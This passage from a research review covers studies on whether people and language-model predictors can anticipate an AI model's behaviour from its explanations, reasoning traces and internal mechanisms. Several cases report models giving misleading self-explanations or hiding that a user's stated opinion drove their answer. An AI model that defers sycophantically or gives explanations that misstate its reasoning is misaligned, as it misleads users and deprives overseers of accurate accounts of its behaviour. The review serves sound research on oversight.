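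| Reverses an assumption ("If A were not B but C...") | 0.36 | 0.40 | +0.04 |
| Adds a relevant fact | 0.76 | 0.82 | +0.06 |
| Replaces a key word ("car" with "sports car") | 0.76 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| Changes a quantity word ("all" with "some") | 0.82 | 0.84 | +0.02 |

The margins of error are 10 to 14 points, so none of the changes is reliable. The differences between types of follow-up are much larger. People did best on the last three types, where the target model tended to repeat its original answer. Across the full set of questions, its answer changed for 35 to 40 percent of these follow-ups, compared with 50 to 53 percent for the other four types. Someone who always predicted that the model would repeat its answer would therefore have done better on the last three types, even without reading an explanation.

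When the follow-up question reversed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss. In one case, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. It gave several reasons, including that Oscars have a different shape and weight and that the game would probably damage them. The follow-up asked whether the Oscars could replace the pins if somebody modified them to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This change removes the problem of shape and weight but not the risk of damage, and a reader can't tell which reason was decisive. A contrastive explanation could have settled this by stating what would have to change for the answer to become "yes".

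### Explanations that state a criterion

Participants also wrote a reason for each prediction, and Hong and Roth used these reasons to work out when explanations helped. They describe four patterns and illustrate them with selected examples.

Explanations helped most when they contained a criterion that people could apply to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned government programs that provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. A participant inferred from the word "eligible" that GPT-4 would answer that few American students are guaranteed a school lunch. Before seeing explanations, people had often assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its original answer.

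That assumption worked well when the follow-up was nearly a paraphrase of the original question. In those cases, people's predictions were usually right already, and the explanation only confirmed them.

Other explanations did not cover the condition changed in the follow-up question. For example, GPT-4 explained that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". One participant pointed out that the follow-up changed the conditions, and was unsure whether GPT-4 would still answer yes.

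Finally, people abandoned correct predictions because some explanations contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and concluded from it that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous.

The usefulness of including a criterion is consistent with earlier evidence, such as the loan experiment with income ranges, that an explanation's coverage matters more than its wording. For example, "Because only eligible students get free lunches" is worded as a reason, but it contains a general condition that a reader can use like a rule.

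A stated criterion helps readers predict a model only if they have the facts to apply it and the model applies it too. In the question about turtles and sharks, readers didn't know what lifespans the model would use. In the question about pork belly, GPT-4 didn't apply the reason it had just given. Hong and Roth also didn't compare explanations with and without a stated criterion, so it remains a plausible hypothesis that adding one would improve people's predictions.

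### Larger gains for language-model predictors

Hong and Roth's two language-model predictors, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, gained about 30 and 15 points on average, compared with 2 for people. Much of this difference may come from the scoring. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people always had to choose "yes" or "no".

GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups that GPT-4 had written, with and without GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations. Without explanations, GPT-4.1 guessed on 77 percent of the follow-ups and was right on 86 percent of those. With explanations, it guessed on 92 percent and was right on 88 percent of those. Counting declined follow-ups as wrong, its overall accuracy rose from 66 to 81 percent, mainly because it declined less often. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 78 to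 85 percent, a gain of 7 points instead of 15.

The language models were also poor substitutes for individual human participants. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction as the participants 60 percent of the time without explanations and 59 percent with them. GPT-4.1 averaged about 57 percent agreement in both cases. Random guessing between two answers would produce 50 percent agreement. With explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with people ranged from 82 percent on follow-ups that added a fact to 30 percent on those that reversed an assumption. Some of the disagreement may be due to people guessing, in which case two people might not have agreed much more often either.

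Chen and colleagues got a more encouraging result on StrategyQA, where GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. But GPT-4 and the people were judging what an explanation implies, which is a more constrained task than predicting what a model will do. In their later paper on types of explanation, Hong and Roth call it an open question how closely language models' predictions match people's. So although Mayne and colleagues found in a large automated study that self-explanations help language models predict another model's behavior, such studies can't establish how much the explanations would help people.

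### Summaries and medical advice

Predicting a paragraph is much harder than predicting "yes" or "no", since nobody can foresee a model's exact wording. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore broke each explanation into separate points and checked whether they reappeared in the model's next output. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explains that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can expect it to mention the ceremony when it summarizes an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics.

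Precision here is the share of an explanation's points that appeared in the new output. Student annotators checked these points for two tasks, summarizing news and answering medical questions.

| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain-of-thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Chain-of-thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
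| Medical suggestions | Post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe a skill, such as summarizing, better than decisions that depend on specific knowledge. A small change to a medical question can also justify very different advice. Someone with chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly, but if they mention a new high-caffeine supplement, the sensible advice is to stop taking it. An explanation of the first answer would not help a reader predict the second. In a larger test of GPT-4 and newer models, with GPT-4 Turbo doing the checking, precision was again higher for summaries (0.66 to 0.93) than for medical suggestions (0.46 to 0.66).

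The high scores for summaries are weak evidence that the explanations helped, because the experiment had no comparison without explanations and almost anyone would expect a news summary to include the key event. The model was also prompted to keep its explanations of summaries abstract and not reveal the article's topic. Abstract points apply to many articles and are easy to satisfy, so they can score well on both measures without giving readers new information.

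The medical scores have a different problem. Annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo broke up only 57 percent of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96 percent of the news explanations. However, when the researchers made the model follow its original explanation while writing its new output, precision rose to 1.00. They took this as evidence that the low medical scores came from the model departing from its explanations rather than from their measurement method.

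### Reading the reasoning of newer models

Participants in these three studies read explanations by GPT-3.5 and versions of GPT-4, which are several generations old. Newer reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and studies of how people read them have mostly measured outcomes other than prediction on new inputs. For example, an online experiment in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones and help the model correct its mistakes.

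*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) came closer to a counterfactual simulation test. The researchers took the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple math problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. Then they showed 80 people four of the earlier sentences and asked which one's removal had changed the later one. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Their accuracy was 38 percent on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21 percent on Qwen-3's. On half of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was correct only 40 percent of the time.

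The correct answers were often sentences that a reader would dismiss as filler. In a problem about a runner, the model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. This is a hard test of whether people understand the text, but a less direct test of what overseers need, because the models solved all of these problems and changing one sentence might not change the final answer.

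Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how steps in a model's reasoning affected its final answer. They restarted the model many times from each point in its reasoning and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which had no effect on its chance of reaching that answer. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models that read the reasoning identified the important steps better than a simple baseline but missed many of them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, likewise found many unexpected behaviors in reasoning models, and the causes of these behaviors were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought.

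## Tests in which a language model does the predicting

A study with people usually covers only a few explanation methods, because every extra method needs more participants. Researchers often choose the best-known methods and use their default settings. If a computer program did the predicting, they could screen many methods first and recruit people only for the promising ones.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, which train a separate machine-learning model to do the predicting. This predictor receives what a human participant would see, such as a census record with its LIME explanation. It learns from examples with the right answers and is then tested on new ones. The table compares its accuracy with that of people. The figures for people on the first question come from Hase and Bansal's experiment, and those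 on the second come from a new study with 20 people per explanation. SHAP is another feature-attribution method.

| Question | Explanation | Trained predictor | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the classifier output? | LIME | 99.8% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.5% | 75.8% |
| | None | 83.7% | 70.7% |
| Will the output rise if this feature rises? | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
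| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |

The explanation that helped the predictor most also helped people most, although people did much worse with it than the predictor did. LIME works well for the second question, whether raising a feature would raise the output, because the sign of the feature's weight nearly gives the answer. A positive SHAP score doesn't imply that the output would rise. But the best method depended on the question. On a third task, spotting a certain kind of error in a model's training data, SHAP helped both the predictor and people, while LIME did not reliably help people.

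The match on the first question is weaker evidence than it looks, because the predictor saw the explanation of the record it was tested on. Hase and Bansal had hidden that explanation from people because it can reveal the answer. A high score also shows only that an explanation contains useful information, which people may be unable to extract, as happened with the heat maps in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment.

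A SimEval needs a new predictor for each explanation method. A language model can read explanations in words without special training, and most later studies have used one as the predictor.

### Scenarios with a built-in shift

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built *ALMANACS*, a standard test of explanation methods with GPT-4 as the predictor. They intended it to complement human studies by letting developers repeatedly adjust and test a method, which would be far too slow with people.

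The test also includes a distribution shift, which is meant to reward more than remembering similar cases. It has 180 scenario templates on topics such as power seeking, hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. Each template has five gaps, with 15 possible phrases for each. An invented example would be "A [nurse] discovers that a [close friend] has been [stealing medicine]. Should she report it?" The training questions use only some of the phrases. The test questions contain new combinations and phrases that never appear in training, so a predictor might have to work out how the target model treats a soldier after seeing only nurses and teachers. The shift is modest, since the rest of the scenario stays the same.

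The questions have no objectively right answer. If they did, an explanation method could help the predictor by teaching it the subject, without revealing anything about the target model.

For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar training questions with the target model's answers. In some conditions it also saw an explanation of each of those answers, but it never saw an explanation of the test question. It then predicted the target model's probability of answering "yes". If that probability is y and the prediction is p, the error is

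y × ln(y / p) + (1 − y) × ln((1 − y) / (1 − p))

A perfect prediction scores 0. Predicting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.8 scores about 0.09. The table shows the average errors for the two target models, which had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Explanation | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Counterfactual | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Self-explanation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
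| Attention (25 most attended words or word parts) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients (25 most influential) | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No kind of explanation reliably improved the predictions. GPT-4 had learned something from the ten examples, since a predictor that always gave the target model's average answer would have scored 0.15 and 0.17. The counterfactuals did best on questions about sycophancy, where they reduced the error for Flan-Alpaca from 0.19 to 0.15. Vicuna's self-explanations appeared to make predictions worse, almost entirely because of one topic, situational awareness, where they raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27.

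One possible reason for these results is that GPT-4 couldn't use explanations at all. To test this, Mills and colleagues replaced the target model with a simple formula that added up five weighted scores, one for each gap, so that they could write explanations they knew to be true. GPT-4's error was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of which gaps mattered most and in which direction, and 0.16 with the actual weights and the scores of the training phrases. Neither explanation covered the phrases that appeared only in the test.

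The weights are a mechanistic explanation, and they helped more than the vague description on partly unfamiliar inputs, as the theories of invariance imply. But the formula was simple, and the predictor could do the arithmetic. Ten people who did part of the main test also showed no clear overall benefit from any explanation, although self-explanations and highlighted words seemed to help them with hiring decisions.

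It is less clear what the failure means for current models. Both target models were small even by 2023 standards, and small models may explain themselves badly. The counterfactuals also gave GPT-4 fairly little information. Each was the most similar training question with a clearly different answer, so GPT-4 got one more example and had to work out which phrase had made the difference.

### Neighbouring records from the same dataset

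Mayne and colleagues obtained much better results with newer models. They tested 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on yes-or-no questions from seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of people, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon resign. The questions in the seventh, Moral Machines, are about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail.

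The researchers wrote each record out in words and paired it with another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. In Moral Machines, the paired scenarios contained the same types of people in different numbers. The researchers used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 in total.

Five language models each saw the first record, the target model's answer to it and the second record, and then predicted the target model's answer to the second. Each made the prediction once without the target model's self-explanation and once with it.

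Self-explanations helped for all 18 target models. The predictors' average accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11 to 37 percent. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, so the explanations removed about a third of the errors. Within the Qwen 3 family, the gain grew steadily with model size, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. This fits the idea that ALMANACS found no benefit partly because its target models were weak.

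Some predictors benefited more than others. Qwen3-32B improved from 65 to 77 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79 to 84 percent. The difference is smaller, but still present, when the gains are measured against each model's initial errors. Qwen3-32B made 34 percent fewer errors and Gemini 3 Flash made 23 percent fewer.

Some of the improvement came from cases where the target model's answer had stayed the same. Predictors wrongly expected it to change in 17 to 39 percent of these cases without explanations, and in 12 to 20 percent with them. People may not share this tendency to expect change. The volunteers in Hong and Roth's experiment with GPT-4 often assumed that the model would repeat its answer, so explanations that reduce the tendency might help them little.

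The gain also varied between datasets, from 43 percent for diabetes to 6 percent for the moral dilemmas in Moral Machines. On those dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models made predictions worse. The predictors made 30 percent more errors after reading Gemma 3 12B's explanations.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. An overseer who believed the explanation would have expected the car to continue both times.

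This is an example of what Mayne and colleagues call a highly misleading explanation, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after seeing it. Depending on the target model, 5 to 15 percent of explanations were of this kind. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so some of these errors might have happened anyway. Others may have occurred because the target model gives different answers to the same question on different occasions, in which case even a perfect explanation of one answer can't guarantee a correct prediction. But most of the errors had other causes. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most frequent answer would have had a normalized gain of 78 percent, compared with the actual 36 percent.

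Explanations helped more when the target model reported high confidence in its answer. They raised prediction accuracy by about 12 points in those cases and by 4.5 points when the model reported low confidence. The confident answers were no more likely to be correct, so an overseer might learn more from the explanation of a confident answer without having more reason to trust the answer.

These results all concern very similar inputs. When the researchers let the paired records differ in up to one, three or five features, the gain for Qwen3-32B shrank as more differences were allowed. Even the more distant records came from the same dataset, so the results don't show how much an explanation would help an overseer predict the model's behavior for a patient unlike any in the data.

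### Reasoning, sentences and single words

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth gave one predictor, GPT-5 mini, several kinds of explanation for the same answers. The target models were three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered questions about Wikipedia passages or abstained if the passage didn't contain the answer. The predictor saw a passage, a question, the target model's answer and an explanation, then predicted the target model's answer to another question about the same passage. There were 1,204 pairs of questions.

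The target model wrote some of the explanations itself, either as chain-of-thought (step-by-step) reasoning or as a short justification written after the answer. The others were feature attributions, for which an algorithm altered parts of the passage to find which sentence or word most influenced the answer, and a fixed template put the result into words. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers the predictor got exactly right.

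| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence plus its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Short justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A single word gives the predictor almost nothing to use on the next question. Adding a word to the key sentence reduced the gain, perhaps because the word drew attention away from the rest of the sentence. Showing three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

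The large difference between reasoning and short justifications seems to conflict with the results of Mayne and colleagues. They found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more useful than the models' raw reasoning, even though the reasoning was about five times as long. This may be because Hong and Roth asked for a concise justification, while Mayne and colleagues asked for a detailed explanation. A predictor may need to know which considerations the model weighed, and it may matter less whether the model wrote them down before or after it answered.

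Reasoning can also help because it happens to contain the answer to the next question. In one case, the predictor had to predict the target model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, it predicted 1890. When given the target model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly changed its prediction to "no answer". This fact about the passage would have helped it predict any careful reader's answer.

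### Explanations borrowed from another model

Researchers can test whether an explanation describes a particular model by using it to predict a different one. Hong and Roth gave the predictor Llama's reasoning, which improved its predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points. The same reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18 points, so about three quarters of the benefit did not depend on which model had produced the reasoning.

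Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison, replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Target models | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations had a statistically reliable advantage of about 2 to 4 points in every model family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models know some things about themselves that an outside observer doesn't. Some of the advantage could come from models having access to their own reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models had an advantage too, even though they don't write any reasoning before they answer.

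In one example, a model's own explanation helped predictors more than another model's explanation of the same answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon resign. GPT-5.2 emphasized that the employee had joined recently, while Claude mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. Five predictors then had to predict GPT-5.2's answer for a second employee, who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five correctly predicted that GPT-5.2 would change its answer when they read its own explanation, but all five were wrong when they read Claude's.

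Such cases are the exception, since explanations borrowed from other models provided around nine tenths of the gain. The predictors apparently learned mostly a sensible way to think about the question, which the models largely shared. This helps an overseer as long as the model behaves like its peers, but it is of little use for anticipating a model's peculiarities, such as GPT-5.2's choice to spare the women in both versions of the dilemma.

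### Training a model to reason predictably

If a predictor can measure how useful a model's reasoning is, developers can also train the model to score better. Hase and Potts did this with models of up to 235 billion parameters in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). They ran the model on two versions of a question and had a predictor infer its answer to one version from its reasoning about the other. If the predictor failed, the model had up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning. The researchers then trained the model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't.

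In one set of experiments, the two versions differed only by a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The predictor had to tell whether the cue had changed the model's answer. Cues often have no effect, so a predictor that always said "no effect" could be right most of the time. Hase and Potts therefore scored predictors by

√(share of affected answers detected × share of unaffected answers recognized)

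A predictor that always predicts "no effect" scores 0 on this measure. Training raised the score by about 35 points on general-knowledge questions and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets. On one of these, a test of logical inference, the predictor detected 12 percent of the affected answers before training and 87 percent afterwards, with false alarms below 3 percent.

In one question, a user asked whether it is morally unacceptable to eat the last donut after your husband has said he wants it, and added that they thought the answer was no. The model agreed both before and after training. Before training, its reasoning gave no sign that the user's opinion had been decisive. After training, the model first argued that the act was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. Training made the model's deference predictable but did not reduce it. The new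 reasoning works like a counterfactual explanation, because a reader can tell what the model would have answered without the user's remark.

The benefits were much smaller for general edits, such as asking the same question about a different object or replacing "most" with "least". Prediction accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this gain came from changes in the model's answers, which had become easier to predict even without the reasoning.

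The training also generalized unevenly. It carried over to cues of a similar type that weren't in the training data, but not from planted cues to general edits or vice versa. It helped little with cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. The score for those rose from 53 to 57, while the score for cues in favor of an answer rose from 34 to 72. An overseer who has seen a model report one kind of influence can't assume that it will report others.

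### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

An automated test is informative only if the predictor uses the explanations. Poché and colleagues found signs that predictors often ignore them. They gave four language models explanations of classifiers that sort short texts, such as biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. The explanations included influential words, written justifications and concepts found inside the classifiers.

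Suppose a biography describes someone who replaces knees at a university hospital. A predictor asked whether the classifier will choose "dentist", "physician" or "surgeon" can answer "surgeon" without knowing anything about the classifier. This helps explain the scores above 0.7 from predictors that had no examples or explanations. Adding examples and explanations often left their predictions unchanged.

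In an extreme case, involving film reviews, the predictors gave the true sentiment nearly every time, whatever they had read. But the classifier misclassified about half of the test reviews, so the predictors could have matched its answers on only about half.

The content of the explanations also had little effect on accuracy. For the class "dentist", one method produced a concept described by words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another produced a concept described by "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty", which counted against the class. Predictors choosing between dentist, physician and surgeon had the same average accuracy, 0.712, with either method's explanations. Explicitly telling the predictors to simulate the classifier generally made them less accurate.

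Three of the four predictors made small gains with explanations, most clearly when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the predictors ignored the explanations completely. They suggest that predictors rely mostly on prior knowledge of the task, and that explanations matter more when this knowledge isn't enough.

One remedy is to hide the class names. If the options are "Class_0", "Class_1" and "Class_2", a predictor that identifies the person in the biography as a surgeon must still use the examples and explanations to infer which label the classifier gives to surgeons.

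However, hiding the class names rewards explanations that reveal them. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this by inventing an explanation that only reveals the names. For instance, it links Class_0 to the concept "surgeon" but gives no information about how the classifier recognizes surgeons or when it makes mistakes. It outperformed every real method they compared it with, because the predictor can go back to solving the task itself once the names are revealed. Removing the word "surgeon" from the explanations wouldn't be enough, because "scalpel" or "operating theatre" would reveal the same thing.

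They recommend that any test with hidden classes include an explanation that reveals the class names, so researchers can see whether a real method does better. They also advise using more cases that the target model gets wrong, choosing new or difficult tasks that a predictor can't easily solve from prior knowledge, and reporting results separately for several predictors.

Some of the other studies already have such safeguards. The ALMANACS questions have no right answer for a predictor to fall back on. Hase and Potts kept only the general edits on which the predictor's own answer differed from the target model's. In Mayne and colleagues' six datasets of personal records, the target models were correct only about 58 percent of the time, so knowing the correct answers would not have helped a predictor much. A predictor could still do well, though, by making the same mistakes as the target.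 The borrowed explanations are also a useful check, because they measure how much a predictor gains from text that another model wrote.

In Hong and Roth's reading tests, the predictor is more likely to answer the question itself instead of predicting the target model's answer, because it can look in the passage. One trick question asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. The target model answered "El Temür", although its own reasoning about the passage described him as the supposed killer of another man, Kusala. Without seeing that reasoning, the predictor made the same mistake and so predicted the target model's answer correctly. After reading the reasoning, it predicted "no answer", which fits the passage better but is not what the target model said.

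Poché and colleagues tested only predictors with up to 15 billion parameters, and did not let them reason before answering. Stronger predictors might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task themselves. Using people instead would not remove this problem, because most of Celar and Byrne's participants kept predicting what a sensible drink-driving app would do, even after reading 16 explanations from an app that got everything wrong.

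## Tests of explanations taken from inside the model

Neither a feature attribution nor a self-explanation describes the process inside the model that turned the input into the output. If the theories of invariance are right, a description of that process should help most on unfamiliar inputs, as long as the model still uses the same process on them. The drink-driving app's process could be described in one line of arithmetic. A language model does billions of calculations for each word, so researchers look for simpler descriptions that cover one task at a time.

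Researchers look for these explanations in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a long list of activations for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can read these numbers to see what information they contain. They can also change the numbers and see whether the output changes, which shows whether the model uses that information.

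### Swapping values between inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used changes of this kind to predict when a model would make mistakes under distribution shift. The target model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. In one task, it answered questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $12."

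The first step is to propose a high-level causal model, a simple account of how the language model might solve the task. Here the causal model has two internal variables: whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound. The answer is "yes" if both are true. Huang and colleagues took this account and those for their other tasks from earlier research.

The second step is to find where the language model stores each variable. Suppose a researcher suspects that one part of the activations holds the upper-bound check. For the question above, the model answers "no", because $12 is above the lower bound but not below the upper one. For another question, about a $6 item and a range of $3 to $9, it answers "yes". The researcher copies the suspected part of the activations from the second question into the first and changes nothing else. If that part holds the upper-bound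 check, the model should now treat $12 as below the upper bound and answer "yes".

An algorithm searches for the part that works best. If r is the list of activations at one place in the model, each swap replaces it with

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_first + QᵀQ r_second

The rows of Q are directions in the space of activations. Multiplying an activation by QᵀQ keeps the part along those directions, and multiplying it by I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. The algorithm adjusts Q over about 10,000 pairs of questions so that the answers after swapping match the high-level model's predictions as often as possible. For price ranges, it found both checks at the token with the whole-number part of the item's price. The lower-bound check was in layers 8 to 10, and the upper-bound check was in layers 11 and 12.

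The third step is the forecast. Suppose the prices are now in pounds, and the model answers "yes" to a question about a £6 item and a range of £3 to £9. If it worked this out in the usual way, both of its checks must have come out true. A program copies each check into several dollar questions that the model is known to answer correctly, and counts how often the answer changes as it should:

score = swaps with the expected answer / all swaps

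A high score means that the model is still using the usual variables, so the program predicts that its answer is correct. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in some other way, so the answer is less likely to be right. Huang and colleagues call this method "counterfactual simulation", but it differs from the prediction test of that name, so "swap test" is a less confusing name.

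### Predicting errors under distribution shift

Huang and colleagues tried the method on five tasks, with two kinds of shift for each.

| Task | What the model has to do | Variable located | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Say whether a price is in a range | The two checks | Pound signs; typos |
| Indirect object identification | Name the person mentioned only once in a sentence | Position of the name | Chinese names; reworded question |
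| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Country | Prompt in Japanese; example cities all from one country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Position of the chosen option | Options labeled Alfa, Bravo and so on; a misleading extra option |
| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction to act as if it doesn't know Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; reworded question |

They compared the swap test with two older approaches. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the tokens in its answer. The other uses a probe, a simple classifier that learns from examples which patterns of activations accompany right and wrong answers. A probe can learn any pattern that correlates with correctness, whether or not the model uses it.

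The measure was AUC-ROC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect method would get 1.

The swap test improved AUC-ROC over the older methods by an average of 13.84 percent across the ten shifts, and it did best on eight of them. The table gives results for seven of the shifts. "Older" is the highest score from confidence or a probe on each shift. This favors the older methods, since nobody would know in advance which of them would do best.

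| Task and shift | Familiar inputs: older | Familiar inputs: swap test | Shifted inputs: older | Shifted inputs: swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, pound signs | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, Japanese prompt | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL, examples from one country | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, misleading option | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
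| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

On familiar inputs, the older methods were slightly better on three of the five tasks. The swap test's advantage came mostly from the shifted inputs. A probe on the last token of the price question scored 0.96 with dollar signs but only 0.63 with pound signs. One would expect this from Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth, since a pattern fitted to familiar data can be very accurate there and still depend on background conditions such as the currency.

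Larger shifts made the difference clearer. In the RAVEL task, the prompt gives two example cities with their countries and then asks about a third. The model was right 89 percent of the time when the example cities were in Vietnam and 72 percent of the time when they were in Suriname. The best confidence score fell from 0.93 with the Vietnamese examples to 0.74 with the Surinamese ones, while the swap test scored 0.93 with both.

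Huang and colleagues also trained probes on the activations that hold the causal variables, but reading the right activations was not always enough to predict well. On the price task, a probe's score fell from 0.96 with dollars to 0.69 with pounds, although it read the same part of the model that the swap test used. With example cities from one country, a probe did almost as well as the swap test.

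The advantage was smaller where researchers knew less about the mechanism. For MMLU, whose questions range from abstract algebra to international law, Huang and colleagues could use only the mechanism for choosing among listed options. That mechanism doesn't explain how the model works out the answer, so it is perhaps surprising that the swap test helped at all.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) measures whether a model applies the same internal process, or circuit, across inputs. In three case studies, this measure helped predict how the model generalizes. *Inside-Out* (2026) uses circuits in image models to choose a model for new data and to monitor its performance under distribution shift.

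### A forecast without a reader

The swap test comes closer than any experiment with people to showing that knowing a mechanism improves prediction on unfamiliar inputs. But a program makes the forecast, and no person reads an explanation. The program predicts only whether an answer is correct, and only after the model has given it. An overseer could use it to decide which answers to check, but not to predict what the model will do.

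Reading a description of the mechanism probably wouldn't help a person much in these tasks. "The model checks the lower bound and then the upper bound" describes the obvious way to do the task, so a reader would expect the model to be right every time, as most people would without the description. The useful information is whether the mechanism is still working on a particular input, and a person can't see that without the swaps.

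The method can also miss errors. If the model wrongly classified a price as below the upper bound and then used that result as usual, the swaps would presumably work as expected and the wrong answer would get a high score. Huang and colleagues found a related problem in early layers, where some variables strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

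The choice of shifts also favored the method. Huang and colleagues changed only details, such as the currency, that should not affect how the model solves the task. This is a reasonable test of invariance, but an overseer may also meet inputs that call for a different way of solving the task, and researchers would then need a new high-level model. Proposing one usually takes prior knowledge of the task. Huang and colleagues expect automated tools to reduce this burden, and they cite their MMLU results as evidence that partial knowledge can be enough.

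### Finding the causes of unplanned behavior

Most questions about a deployed model's behavior concern something odd that a user noticed rather than a well-studied task. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, an automated system that finds odd behavior and tests explanations of it by editing the prompt.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain some animation code. A function in the code, randomNum, multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its "max" parameter, rounds down and adds its "min" parameter. With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said the range was 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts.

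A language model acting as the investigator edited the prompt to find the cause. When it renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. The error rate was 57 percent with "upper" and "lower" and 20 percent with "range" and "offset". Removing the rest of the code made little difference. A comment explaining the actual roles of "max" and "min" reduced the error rate only to 73 percent. Gemma evidently relied on what the names suggested instead of following the arithmetic.

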